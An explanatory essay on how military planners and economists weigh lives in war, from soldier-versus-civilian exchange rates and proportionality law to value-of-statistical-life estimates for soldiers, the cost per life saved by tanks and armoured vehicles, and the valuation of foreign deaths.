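# How military analysis weighs human lives, and what changes when every life counts the same

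## What it means to put a weight on a life

Military planners compare options for decisions such as whether to bomb a building or send troops into it, how to aim a missile force, or whether to go to war at all. Nearly every option kills somebody, and different options kill different people. Flying high, for example, is safer for an aircraft's crew but can be more dangerous for the people below. To rank the options, a planner has to weigh some deaths against others, so the ranking depends on how much each death counts. Planners sometimes state that weight openly, but more often they don't, and an observer can only try to infer it from the choice.

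These comparisons commonly involve five groups: a state's own soldiers, its own civilians, its allies, foreign civilians and enemy soldiers. The boundaries between them are not always clear. Contractors who die supporting an army abroad are civilians, yet Hausken (2016), in *Cost benefit analysis of war*, added 3,258 of them to the American dead in Iraq at the same price as a soldier. Foreign civilians may be citizens of the enemy state, a neutral state or the country an army has come to defend.

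A *weight* on a life is the number by which a calculation multiplies a death in a given group. When deaths are the only thing at stake, only the ratios between weights matter, so an analyst can simply give their own side's soldiers a weight of 1. A foreign civilian with a weight of 0.5 then counts half as much as a soldier. The *exchange rate* is the number of deaths in one group that a decision-maker treats as equal to one death in another, here two civilians per soldier. *Equal weighting* gives every death the same positive weight, whatever the person's nationality or side. The weight must be positive because giving every death a weight of zero would also treat everyone alike, but would ignore all deaths.

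### A strike or a raid

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy headquarters in a foreign town. An air strike would kill 60 foreign civilians and none of the army's own soldiers. A ground raid would kill 4 of its soldiers and 10 foreign civilians. Both would succeed. With a weight of 1 on each soldier and *w* on each civilian, the strike costs 60*w* and the raid costs 4 + 10*w*. The strike is better only if

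60*w* < 4 + 10*w*, so 50*w* < 4, so *w* < 0.08.

That figure, 0.08, is the *break-even weight*, at which the two options come out equal and above or below which a different one comes out ahead. It corresponds to 12.5 civilians per soldier, the 50 extra civilians the strike would kill divided by the 4 soldiers it would save.

| Weight on a foreign civilian | Cost of the strike | Cost of the raid | Better option |
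|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 14 | Raid |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5 | Raid |
| 0.08 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 3 | 4.5 | Strike |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Strike |

A planner could count a foreign civilian's life as a tenth of a soldier's and still prefer the raid. But equal weighting would favour the strike if the raid killed 51 soldiers instead of 4, because the raid would then kill 61 people in total, compared with 60 for the strike.

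Suppose a commander orders the strike without stating a weight. An observer can still infer an *implied weight*, which is the unstated weight behind what a person, rule or system chooses. Here the observer can infer only that the weight is no higher than 0.08, and only if the options differed in nothing but the deaths. If the raid had half the strike's chance of success, the commander might have valued civilians highly and still chosen the strike.

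The sums so far leave out enemy soldiers. This makes no difference if both options kill 20 of them, because those deaths cancel. But if the strike kills 20 while the raid kills 12 and captures 8, then with a weight of *v* on each enemy soldier, the strike is better when 50*w* + 8*v* < 4. Giving enemy soldiers the same weight as foreign civilians lowers the break-even value of *w* from 0.08 to about 0.069. Counting each enemy death as a small gain, with *v* = −0.1, raises it to 0.096.

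Lawyers and philosophers argue about this choice. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) starts with an attack that an army can make from the air, killing more enemy civilians, or on the ground, losing more of its own troops. The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses "priority of combatants" for the view that states may, or must, give a certain priority to protecting their own soldiers over sparing enemy civilians. "A certain priority" could mean a weight of 0.9 or 0.05, and in the invented case those two weights lead to opposite orders.

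### The forms a weight takes

An analyst can weight lives by putting a price on each one. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If an analyst values a soldier on their own side at $9 million and a foreign civilian at $0.9 million, the civilian's weight relative to the soldier is 0.1. Prices also let the analyst compare deaths with fuel, aircraft and oil, which a ratio between lives cannot do.

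The weight can also be a ceiling on expected civilian casualties. Some armed forces have standing orders that require a higher officer's approval for any strike expected to exceed it. In Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, experts report that this ceiling has fallen in recent conflicts from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. With a ceiling of 30, the invented strike would need a higher officer's approval. The ceiling would not specify how many soldiers that officer should risk to avoid the civilian casualties.

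A strict order of priority differs from an exchange rate because no number of deaths in the lower group can outweigh one death in the higher group. Under "own soldiers first", the strike would remain the better option even if it killed 6,000 civilians. Under "civilians first", the raid would remain better even if it killed 400 soldiers. No positive weight on the lower group, however small, reproduces such an order in every case. A weight of zero doesn't either, because deaths in the lower group still break ties. Much of the ethical debate uses this language of priority. Bohrer and Osiel, for example, compare putting soldiers' safety first, putting all civilians first, and valuing all lives equally.

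A weight of zero is the easiest to overlook because nobody has to write it down. An analyst who leaves a group out of the table gives its deaths a weight of zero, perhaps only because data are missing.

Finally, a weight can be negative, so that a death counts as a gain. Some models of nuclear war include such weights, and Ukraine's ePoints system puts explicit numbers on them. Drone units submit videos of their hits and spend the points they earn on more drones. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that a killed Russian infantryman was worth 12 points, citing a post by Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister; the full list of values is secret. The previous autumn, officials had doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, after Russia pulled its equipment back from the front and sent small groups of infantry forward. In *Updated e-Points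 system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quotes Fedorov calling the scheme a direct incentive, because units that destroy more targets receive more resources.

Those points reflect military usefulness, not a judgment of what a Russian life is worth. According to a newspaper report, *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, using a drone to capture a soldier earns 120 points, ten times the reward for killing one, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. The points still work as weights, since a unit short of drones has a reason to act on them.

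### What the law asks

Two rules of the law of war bear directly on these choices. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks on military objectives that are expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Planners must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, proportionality binds states under customary law in civil wars as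 well as international ones.

Neither rule contains an exchange rate. Proportionality compares deaths with military advantage, though the two have no common unit, and it does not count enemy soldiers' deaths as harm. The law comes much closer to weighting civilians equally. At the 2016 meeting that Gisel records, several of the roughly twenty specialists held that "a life is a life", whichever side the civilian belongs to. Nobody disagreed, except one expert, who thought medical staff might count for more because they save others.

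The experts disagreed about whether the safety of the attacker's own soldiers counts as a military advantage. Most accepted that it can in some circumstances, above all when troops are under fire. Many rejected it for operations planned in advance, partly because a commander could then justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger. The meeting also discussed a case close to the invented one. Planners rule out a guided weapon because it would do excessive harm to the 20 to 30 civilians in a building. They send special forces instead, who discover on the way that the enemy is expecting them. Several experts said the new danger to the troops did not make the guided weapon lawful, because calling off the raid would save the soldiers just as well, and none said it did. Comparing 60*w* with 4 + 10*w* leaves out that third option, which kills nobody in the attack but gives up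 the headquarters as a target.

### Two ways to describe what states do

Hausken offers a general formula for the decision to start a war. It sorts everything gained and lost into human lives (*H*), economic value (*E*) and influence (*I*), which covers prestige, power and the ability to shape later events. With *G* for gains and *L* for losses, the value of the war to a given actor is

*u* = *a*<sub>H</sub>(*H*<sub>G</sub> − *H*<sub>L</sub>) + *a*<sub>E</sub>(*E*<sub>G</sub> − *E*<sub>L</sub>) + (1 − *a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>E</sub>)(*I*<sub>G</sub> − *I*<sub>L</sub>).

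The three multipliers add up to 1, and a positive weighted total favours war. A human rights group might set *a*<sub>H</sub> at 1, a firm that profits from the war might set *a*<sub>E</sub> high, and a dictator might set *a*<sub>H</sub> at zero.

The analysis therefore weights lives twice. An analyst first puts a price on each death inside *H*, and the multiplier *a*<sub>H</sub> then weights human value as a whole. In an illustration based on the Iraq War of 2003 to 2011, Hausken prices an American death at $9 million and assumes that the US government values Iraqi deaths and injuries at one tenth of American ones. The human losses come to $179 billion for Americans and $270 billion for Iraqis, compared with $68 billion for Iraqi deaths and injuries that Saddam Hussein's government would supposedly have caused without the war. Someone who set *a*<sub>H</sub> at 1, and so cared only about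 lives, would still value one American life as much as ten Iraqi lives.

The other terms are far larger. Hausken puts the net economic gain at $1 trillion and the net gain in influence at $2 trillion, so three equal multipliers give a total of +0.873 and a recommendation to fight. If the economic and influence multipliers stay equal to each other, the formula recommends against war only when *a*<sub>H</sub> exceeds about 0.8. A dollar of human loss then counts as much as nearly eight dollars of anything else, which means pricing an American life at about $71 million. These results show how the formula works but are poor evidence about the war itself, because Hausken picked the $7 trillion in gross economic gains hypothetically, to show how someone could justify the invasion, and calls the influence figures extremely hard to estimate. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Discretionary Wars* (2019) uses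 nearly the same three categories for five American wars but tabulates each separately, because politicians, generals and industry may weight them differently. This avoids a contestable total and leaves readers to weigh the categories themselves.

In *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, Yagil Levy starts from how states act in war. Levy argues that states develop a "death hierarchy", a ranking of the value of their soldiers' lives, their own civilians' lives and the lives of enemy noncombatants. The hierarchy results from three conflicting demands: to protect the state's own civilians, to respect the immunity of noncombatants, and to avoid losing soldiers, whose deaths democracies have found harder to accept since the Cold War. Lowering the risk to one group tends to raise it for another. Levy asks who carries the most risk in a given campaign. It may be soldiers from the upper middle class, soldiers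 from poorer or minority families, the state's own civilians, or enemy noncombatants.

The order can change, sometimes within a single campaign. American-led forces halted their first assault on the Iraqi city of Fallujah in April 2004 under criticism of civilian deaths. Their second assault, that November, began with stricter rules of engagement but killed more civilians. Stated policy is therefore weak evidence of the weights an army applies, so Levy looks at the ratios of deaths between groups. A ratio can also change because the mission changed or the enemy grew stronger, and governments and outside organisations dispute the counts, so Levy combines several ratios and checks them against what troops did on the ground.

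A hierarchy also contains less information than a set of weights. Two commanders may both rank their soldiers above foreign civilians, but one gives a civilian a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.05. In the invented case, the first sends in the troops and the second bombs.

### Equal worth and equal weight

Levy tries to explain these rankings but leaves open whether they are right. It is easy to confuse equal worth, the moral claim that nobody's life matters less because of their nationality or because they wear a uniform, with equal weight, which means counting each life the same in a calculation. Equal worth is a reason to use equal weights, but it doesn't settle the matter. A lifeguard hired to watch one beach need not think the swimmers on the next beach are worth less, and a government may think it owes special protection to people it has sent into danger. People who agree that all lives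 are equal can still disagree about whether such duties can justify a weight of 0.08 on a foreign civilian, or any weight below 1.

An analyst can also use equal weights without any view about human worth, to test whether a conclusion depends on unequal ones. And some people who firmly believe in equal worth object to putting any weight on a life. Hausken raises the case of a family of five who could survive by killing an elderly neighbour for what the neighbour owns, and replies that a high enough value on the neighbour's life rules out the killing if the family can be saved some other way. A follower of Kant would still object, because a large enough family would outweigh any finite value placed on the neighbour's life.

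## The price put on one's own soldiers

Economists' interest in pricing lives goes back to a study that gave no weight to the lives of American bomber crews. The economist Banzhaf (2013) describes the study in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for it, to design a first strike, a nuclear attack that opens a war. Edwin Paxson's team at RAND looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage with a fixed budget in dollars and a fixed stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. After working through more than 400,000 combinations, the team recommended in 1950 sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys carrying no nuclear weapon. Soviet defences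 would shoot down many of the planes, but enough would get through.

The budget covered buying, running and maintaining the force, but not the deaths of its crews, because nobody at RAND knew what number to put on them. It therefore counted only the money spent on a decoy meant to draw fire.

Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious about the zero weight on crews and about the aircraft it helped to select, since they wanted the new turbojets. They also complained that RAND had based every bomber in North America, although the real plans used forward bases for refuelling, and that it had assumed a single strike. Because the model included no second mission, it left out even the military value of keeping crews alive. These assumptions also favoured propeller planes, so the zero weight was not the only reason RAND recommended them.

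RAND also ran a variant that minimised lives lost per unit of damage, and others that minimised dollars or tons of aircraft. But the variant that minimised lives gave no weight to money, just as the main model gave no weight to crews' lives, and none of the models weighed lives against money.

### The criterion problem

Economists at RAND studied the question of what to count, and in what units, which they called the "criterion problem". Jack Hirshleifer wrote a memo about the bombing study within months. He thought part of the problem was that the model fixed the stock of fissile material. The Air Force could buy more over several years, but the model didn't allow for that, so the spare money went to decoys. He thought the larger problem was that prices were missing from the model. Suppose it costs $10,000 to train a replacement airman, but the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 worth of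 equipment than lose the man. Then the Air Force values him at $15,000 or more, and the model should set his price at the most it would give up to save him.

Nobody knew the most that society would spend to save a soldier. Hirshleifer, Armen Alchian, Charles Hitch and three colleagues wrote in 1951 that society must have "some exchange ratio between human lives and dollars", because it won't spend without limit to save one. But they said economists who tried to predict the ratio would be on very uncertain ground. As a stopgap, they proposed showing commanders only the efficient options, those that lose the fewest lives for a given sum.

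An invented example shows how a commander's choice of force implies a value for an airman's life. Force A costs $1 billion and would lose 500 airmen, force B costs $1.2 billion and would lose 300, and force C costs $1.6 billion and would lose 200. Going from A to B costs $1 million for each life saved, and going from B to C costs $4 million. A commander who picks B implicitly values each airman's life at between $1 million and $4 million.

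The economists disagreed about how to use such a number. In 1951 Alchian's group wanted analysts to learn the ratio early, if they could, and design the force around it. In 1960 Hitch and Roland McKean thought that no past decision, court award or earnings figure gave a generally valid value for a life. They preferred to let the people in charge choose among the efficient options.

### What ejection seats implied

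In a 1963 Harvard dissertation supervised by Thomas Schelling and Arthur Smithies, Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, tried to work out how much the Air Force valued its airmen's lives. He looked for decisions in which it had already accepted losing equipment to save men. One was a rule in its manual on when a pilot who had lost the artificial "feel" of the controls should eject and when he should try to land. Ejecting more readily saves pilots but wrecks more aircraft. By accepting those extra wrecks, the Air Force implicitly valued a pilot at $270,000 or more, which training costs alone could justify.

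The second case was an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing it. Carlson added typical overruns and yearly upkeep, assumed the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and arrived at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million per life. Both this figure and the lower one from the manual are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who accepts a trade shows only that the lives were worth at least that much to them.

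Carlson noticed that generals such as Curtis LeMay had often been pilots themselves and identified with the men in the cockpit. Carlson also noticed that expensive safety equipment raised morale, so some of the $9 million may have paid for loyalty. At times Carlson suggested that the Air Force overvalued pilots and that higher levels of government should check its decisions.

The dissertation contains the beginnings of another method. Pilots received about $2,280 a year in extra pay for a peacetime job that raised their yearly risk of death by roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life. Banzhaf prints these risks as percentage points, but the arithmetic is correct only if they are probabilities. Carlson never did the division, and instead described the choice in terms of risk, as a pilot deciding whether to take the job would have seen it.

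### From lives to small risks

Schelling did join the two. In *The life you save may be your own*, Schelling (1968) called the worth of a human life a question too awesome for an economist and asked instead what it is worth to make death a little less frequent. "Worth to whom?" Schelling asked, and answered "to the people who may die". This second step mattered as much as the first, because Carlson's figures measured what a general would give up to save a pilot, while Schelling wanted to know what the pilot would give up to be safer.

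Banzhaf gives the example of a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of dying by 1 in 500,000, so the city can expect two fewer deaths. Residents only have to say what they would pay for this very small cut in their own risk, not what a life is worth.

Dividing that payment by the cut in risk gives the value of a statistical life (VSL). Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi (2024), in *The Military VSL*, imagine a worker choosing between two jobs that are identical, except that one is perfectly safe and the other kills 1 worker in 100,000 each year. The worker will take the dangerous job only for an extra $110 a year. So

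VSL = $110 ÷ (1/100,000) = $11,000,000.

Together, 100,000 such workers receive $11 million a year in extra pay, and on average one of them dies, but none of them has agreed to die for that sum.

Real jobs are never identical, so economists estimate the premium statistically. *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings* (Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan, 2013) describes the usual method, which relates the logarithm of each worker's hourly wage to the death rate in their line of work, holding education, union membership, region and other factors constant. To use invented figures, if one more death per 100,000 workers goes with wages 0.3 per cent higher, and the average wage is $20 an hour, the premium is 6 cents an hour, or $120 over a year of 2,000 hours. Across 100,000 workers, that gives a VSL of $12 million. The results depend heavily on the data and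 on what the analyst controls for. Published estimates range from zero to about $40 million, though Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan think that better data and methods narrow the range to between $4 million and $10 million in 2010 dollars.

The figure applies only to small risks spread over people whom nobody can name in advance. Banzhaf told Marketplace's *How to value a life, statistically speaking* that when a six-year-old falls down a well, nobody asks whether she is worth $10 million or $20 million before getting her out. Analysts also can't freely scale the figure up to large risks, because someone who would pay $110 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 can rarely pay $1.1 million to remove a risk of 1 in 10.

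Economists generally find that the size of the risk begins to matter for the VSL at around 1 in 1,000, or 100 in 100,000. The average American who deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan took on an extra risk of 45 in 100,000, well below that threshold. Navy SEALs who deployed there had a total risk of about 800 in 100,000, eight times the threshold, and Carlson's pilots were also above it, so the VSL is least reliable for the soldiers in the most danger.

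### A figure for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department had no standard value of a statistical life when Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi wrote, although civilian departments had used one for years. To fill the gap, they drew on 1,025 estimates from 68 studies of wages and risk, focused mainly on the studies that use a complete US census of workplace deaths, and averaged the estimates that each study's authors preferred. The result was $11.8 million in 2021 dollars, or $11.4 million after correcting for publication bias. The Department of Transportation uses the same $11.8 million for 2021, and $13.7 million for 2024.

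The final article keeps the recommendation and still describes the Defense Department as having no standard of its own. There is no public sign that the department has adopted one since. Agencies can also withdraw a standard after adopting it. In February, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its VSL guidance less than two years after publishing it, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate the benefits of rules the agency wanted.

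The $11.8 million is a civilian figure. Kniesner and colleagues propose that the Pentagon value a cut in a soldier's risk at what American workers in general would pay for it. Soldiers may accept less. When Greenberg and colleagues compared re-enlistment bonuses with death rates for roughly 430,000 US Army soldiers, they found a VSL between $500,000 and $900,000, less than a tenth of the civilian one. Perhaps people who re-enlist mind danger less, or serve for reasons unrelated to money. If Schelling's answer to "worth to whom?" is right, there is some case for using the lower figure, and a Pentagon that did so would buy much less armour. But a government can reasonably decide that soldiers' greater willingness to serve is no reason to protect them less than road users.

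### Tanks and infantrymen

Another group of studies uses Carlson's method to infer the value that American military decisions placed on soldiers' lives. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution*, studied the US Army on the Western Front of the Second World War. Divisions with many tanks cost more money but put fewer men in the line of fire than divisions with many foot soldiers. Over a 10.8-month deployment, an early armoured division cost $5.14 billion and an infantry division $2.2 billion, both in 2009 dollars. In September 1943 the Army cut the standard armoured division from 390 tanks to 263 and from 14,643 troops to 10,937, and it later enlarged the airborne division.

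They typed in or matched records of all 144,534 deaths in American ground divisions, reconstructed where each of 67 divisions was on each day, and added more detailed data on 162 engagements with German forces. Their cost equation is, in outline,

cost = *P* × mission success − *V* × American deaths + other factors.

*P* is the cost of an extra unit of success. *V* is the cost of losing one fewer soldier while achieving the same success. The researchers interpret *V* as the value the government implicitly put on a soldier's life.

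Simply comparing tank crews' deaths with infantrymen's would mislead, because commanders gave them different jobs. So Rohlfs and colleagues first predicted each unit's progress and deaths from its type and from whether the Army had reorganised it yet, adjusting for terrain, weather, nearby enemy forces and other conditions. They then used the predictions in the cost equation. This method works only if no type of division got missions that were harder in ways the data don't record.

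At the infantry's level of equipment, saving one more life by adding tanks cost up to $0.5 million. At the armoured divisions' level, it cost from $2 million to $6 million or more. Judging by wages, young American men of the 1940s valued their own lives at about $1 million to $2 million, so the Army seems to have undervalued infantrymen's lives and somewhat overvalued those of tank crews.

The gap matters even to someone who doesn't accept any price on a life. Suppose $3 million spent on tanks saves one man in an armoured division, while $0.5 million saves one in the infantry. Moving $3 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save six. Giving equal weight to the lives of a country's own soldiers would have favoured such moves until saving a life cost the same in both. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that the 1943 reorganisation moved in this direction, making armoured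 divisions much cheaper with little increase in deaths. The larger airborne division cut deaths sharply for little extra money.

The estimated cost of a life changes a good deal with the choice of controls, and in a few versions of the estimate the more expensive units lost more men, which would make *V* negative. Comparing each division only with itself before and after its reorganisation gives $0.3 million to $0.4 million. A gap in costs also doesn't prove that the army cared more about some soldiers than others. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest that armoured troops had more training and experience, so part of the difference may reflect their usefulness. Conservative senior officers had also been slow to adopt tanks between the wars, and an army can undervalue its infantry unintentionally if it doesn't know how many lives a tank would save.

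### Armour for vehicles

The same difficulty comes up in a better-known dispute about vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US Army replaced lightly armoured vehicles with medium ones, and then about 9,000 of the medium ones with heavy ones. Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan evaluated both changes, and Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan summarise their work. Security reviewers made Rohlfs and Sullivan call the vehicles Types 1 to 3 and the war zone "Theater A". But in a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Breaking Defense (2012), they compared factory-armoured Humvees with MRAPs, the heavy vehicles that the Pentagon bought to withstand mines and roadside bombs.

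| Vehicle | Armour | Purchase price | Cost of three years in the war zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Light | $50,000 | $143,000 |
| Type 2 | Medium | $170,000 | $345,000 |
| Type 3 | Heavy | $600,000 | $780,000 |

*All figures are in 2010 dollars.*

Rohlfs and Sullivan used 71 months of records to relate each battalion's deaths to the vehicles it had, adjusting for its size and make-up, the month and the province. They then divided the extra cost of a better vehicle by the deaths it prevented. In their preferred estimates, moving infantry units from light to medium armour cost $1 million to $2 million per life saved. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, as quoted in Bertuca's *MRAP Money* (2012), one infantry life was saved for every seven medium vehicles. At an extra $202,000 per vehicle, that is about $1.4 million per life, which is consistent with the preferred estimates. Medium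 vehicles did not detectably reduce deaths in armoured, cavalry and support units.

The heavy vehicles did not appreciably reduce deaths in any type of unit. Each one cost $435,000 more than a medium vehicle over three years, so at the study's threshold of $7.5 million per life, the Army would have needed to save one life for every 17 vehicles to justify the extra cost. If the heavy armour saved nobody, no value of a statistical life, however high, could justify buying it as protection.

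The Pentagon boasted that MRAPs had saved countless lives, and said that troops in one were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee. Lamb (2017), in *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, also holds that they cut casualty rates compared with up-armoured Humvees, and criticises the Pentagon for buying them so late. The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, reply to a third critic, Franz Gayl. They accept that an MRAP is safer once a bomb goes off. But insurgents who find that bombs no longer kill the people inside may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safer may take more risks. Units with heavy vehicles also used tanks less, and reportedly avoided some dirt roads and bridges because of the weight. These effects show up in a unit's total deaths but not in deaths per explosion.

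Deaths across the whole unit are the right thing to count when judging what the money bought, but they are much harder to measure. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in the theatre, with large swings from month to month, and the detailed vehicle data covered about a fifth of its units. Gayl was right that the official totals missed some early heavy vehicles, though Rohlfs and Sullivan doubt there were enough to matter. Even their favourable result for medium armour ranges from $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved, depending on how they calculate it. They found no benefit from heavy armour, which is decent evidence against a very large benefit but doesn't rule out a moderate one. They also did not measure whether the vehicles helped units complete their missions.

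The value that buying MRAPs implied for a soldier's life depends on how many lives officials expected the vehicles to save. The heavy vehicles cost about $50 billion across all the services. Officials who expected them to save 5,000 lives were paying $10 million for each, close to an ordinary VSL. If the vehicles saved only 500, the cost was $100 million per life, but that figure reflects a mistaken forecast more than how much officials cared. The death toll afterwards doesn't reveal what officials expected, so it isn't enough to work out the implied value. The same applies to the tanks of 1943.

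### Conscripts, generals and privates

A wage premium can measure how much someone values safety only if they were free to turn the job down, and conscripts were not. If a government drafts people and pays them nothing extra for the danger, the premium is zero, but that doesn't mean they place no value on staying alive. Volunteers' premiums are not much better as a measure, because people who volunteer for dangerous work tend to mind the danger less or need the money more than others do.

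Rohlfs estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) for young American men during the Vietnam War from what they did to avoid the draft, a method Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan also describe. Men could lower their chance of being drafted by going to college, or avoid the draft by enlisting, which let them choose their branch and gave them better odds of survival than draftees had. Rohlfs used the increases in college attendance and enlistment to estimate that avoiding the draft was worth about $30,000 to a man equally inclined to go to college or not, and $117,000 to a man equally inclined to enlist or not. Dividing these amounts by the difference in the risk of death gives a VSL of $1.6 million to $5.2 million from college and $7.4 million to $12.1 million from enlistment, in 2010 dollars.

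Both ranges are upper limits, because they treat death as the only thing wrong with being drafted, when draftees also had their careers delayed and lost their say in where to serve. Rohlfs trusts the higher range more, since many men who wanted to avoid the draft could not afford college. Comparing that range with the $500,000 to $900,000 from modern re-enlistment bonuses suggests how far a volunteer's price can fall below a reluctant man's, though the two studies differ in period and method. An army that valued its conscripts' safety at a volunteer's price would probably protect them too little.

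People with higher incomes will usually pay more for safety, so a VSL tied to income is higher for soldiers of higher rank, who earn more. Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi multiply $11.8 million by each soldier's basic pay and divide by average national income, $70,930. This gives a VSL of $3.2 million for a private in the lowest grade, who earns $19,488 a year, and $27.6 million for a brigadier general, who earns $166,009. The calculation assumes that the VSL rises exactly in proportion to income, an *income elasticity* of 1. Other studies put the elasticity between 0.6 and 1.4, and the choice considerably changes the ratio between the two values.

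| Income elasticity | VSL of a private | VSL of a brigadier general | Privates per general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $5.4 million | $19.7 million | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | $3.2 million | $27.6 million | 8.5 |
| 1.4 | $1.9 million | $38.8 million | 20 |

The case for using such figures is that doing so respects what people would choose for themselves. A private might prefer a pay rise to a safer vehicle that costs the same. But the Army doesn't offer privates that choice, and it sets their pay. If it valued lives by pay, it could make armour look like a worse investment by holding wages down. Basic pay also omits housing allowances and bonuses, so the low figures would be too low even if pay were the right measure.

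Kniesner and colleagues recommend the single figure for nearly all purposes and keep the pay-based range for testing whether a conclusion depends on the figure used. They reject adjustments for race, sex or age as unfair. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave elderly people a lower VSL in 2003, but a public outcry forced it to back down.

A general, a bomb-disposal expert or a SEAL with ten years of training may still be harder to replace than a private. An analyst can enter the cost of training a successor, or the effect on the mission, as a separate item. This separates the soldier's usefulness to the army from the value of the soldier's life, which Carlson's method could not do. A general's VSL therefore need not exceed a private's, even in a calculation that gives the general more protection.

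### People outside the budget

All these studies put a price on American lives, and none of them shows how much anyone else's life should count. RAND treated damage to the Soviet Union as the goal. Rohlfs and colleagues' cost equation for the Second World War includes American deaths but no French or German ones. Suppose that, for every seven vehicles in the vehicle study, armour saved one soldier but led insurgents to bomb markets instead, killing three civilians. The cost per life saved would still be $1.4 million, although two more people would have died than without the armour.

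Schelling's principle does not by itself exclude foreigners. People who live beneath an air strike may die in it, and they too would give up something to be safer. But their willingness to pay doesn't affect the Pentagon's budget, and an analyst who counts only the benefits to the people a budget is meant to serve will leave it out. Whom to include must be decided before any VSL is applied. Whether soldiers should accept more danger to spare civilians must also be decided first, and it can't be determined from wage data.

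A more accurate VSL for soldiers doesn't help with this either. In the invented choice between a strike and a raid, the strike saves 4 soldiers and kills 50 more civilians. If a soldier's life is valued at $11.8 million, the two options are equal when a civilian's life is valued at $944,000. At $5.8 million, the average for Americans who died in Iraq and Afghanistan when the VSL follows their pay, the break-even value is $464,000. Both correspond to a weight of 0.08 on a civilian's life relative to a soldier's. A planner who refines the soldiers' figure still won't know whether the right weight is above or below that.

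## Foreign deaths in the accounts of a war

An economist adding up the costs of a war has four main ways to value a foreigner's death. The simplest is to leave it out. The economist can also use what people in the victim's country would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, what the public at home would pay to prevent the foreigner's death, or the value of a statistical life (VSL) used for citizens at home. With an American VSL of $11.8 million, the value assigned to an Iraqi death can range from zero to that full amount.

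### Four prices for one death

American regulators usually leave foreigners out of their cost-benefit analyses. Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, quotes 2003 guidance in which the White House told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens. The case for this is that a government spends its citizens' money and answers to them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, whom Dana cites, also doubt that Americans value foreign lives enough to justify the effort and error involved in estimating that value.

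Dana replies that even a small weight per death produces a large total if enough people die. Climate change, Dana's subject, would kill far more than eight foreigners for each American, so foreign deaths would add up to more than American deaths even at a weight of one eighth. The same is true of the Iraq war. According to Common Dreams (2013), the Costs of War project at Brown University counted at least 134,000 Iraqi civilians who died as a direct result of the war in its first ten years. That is about 30 for every American service member who died there. At a weight of one eighth, the civilian deaths would still outweigh the American deaths by almost four to one.

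Using the victim country's own VSL follows Schelling's answer to "worth to whom?", since it asks what the people at risk would pay. Analysts rarely have good wage studies from a country at war, so they scale the American figure by income, as Kniesner and colleagues did for privates and generals:

VSL in Iraq = $11.8 million × (Iraqi income ÷ American income)<sup>*e*</sup>,

where *e* is the income elasticity. Average income in 2021 was roughly $5,000 a head in Iraq and $70,930 in the United States. With an elasticity of 1, an Iraqi VSL comes to about $0.83 million, a weight of 0.07. An elasticity of 0.6 gives $2.4 million and one of 1.4 gives $0.29 million, so a technical choice changes the price of a death eightfold.

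An Iraqi government choosing between a safer road and a new hospital would have good reason to use such a figure, because Iraqis would pay for both. A foreign army has a much weaker case for using it. Poor people offer less for safety because they have less money, which doesn't mean they care less about staying alive. The army also imposes a risk on the people under its aircraft, and the sum they would demand to accept that risk can be far larger than anything they could afford to pay to avoid it.

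Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, recommend a different default, the amount people at home would pay to protect foreigners. Dana gives the fullest argument for it. Cost-benefit analysts are supposed to accept people's preferences without judging them. If they count what Americans will pay for expensive trainers and large cars, they should also count what Americans will pay to keep strangers alive. Some economists object to counting altruism because this can count the same benefit twice, once for the person saved and once for the person who is glad about it. Dana points out that this can't happen in a purely American account, which leaves out what the foreigners themselves would pay.

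If each of 250 million American adults would give one cent to prevent one death in Iraq, preventing that death would be valued at $2.5 million. For the value to reach $11.8 million, each would have to give just under five cents. At that rate, preventing 100,000 deaths would cost every adult nearly $5,000, which many would refuse to pay. So analysts can't simply multiply an answer about one death by the number of deaths. They would have to ask people what they would pay to prevent the whole death toll.

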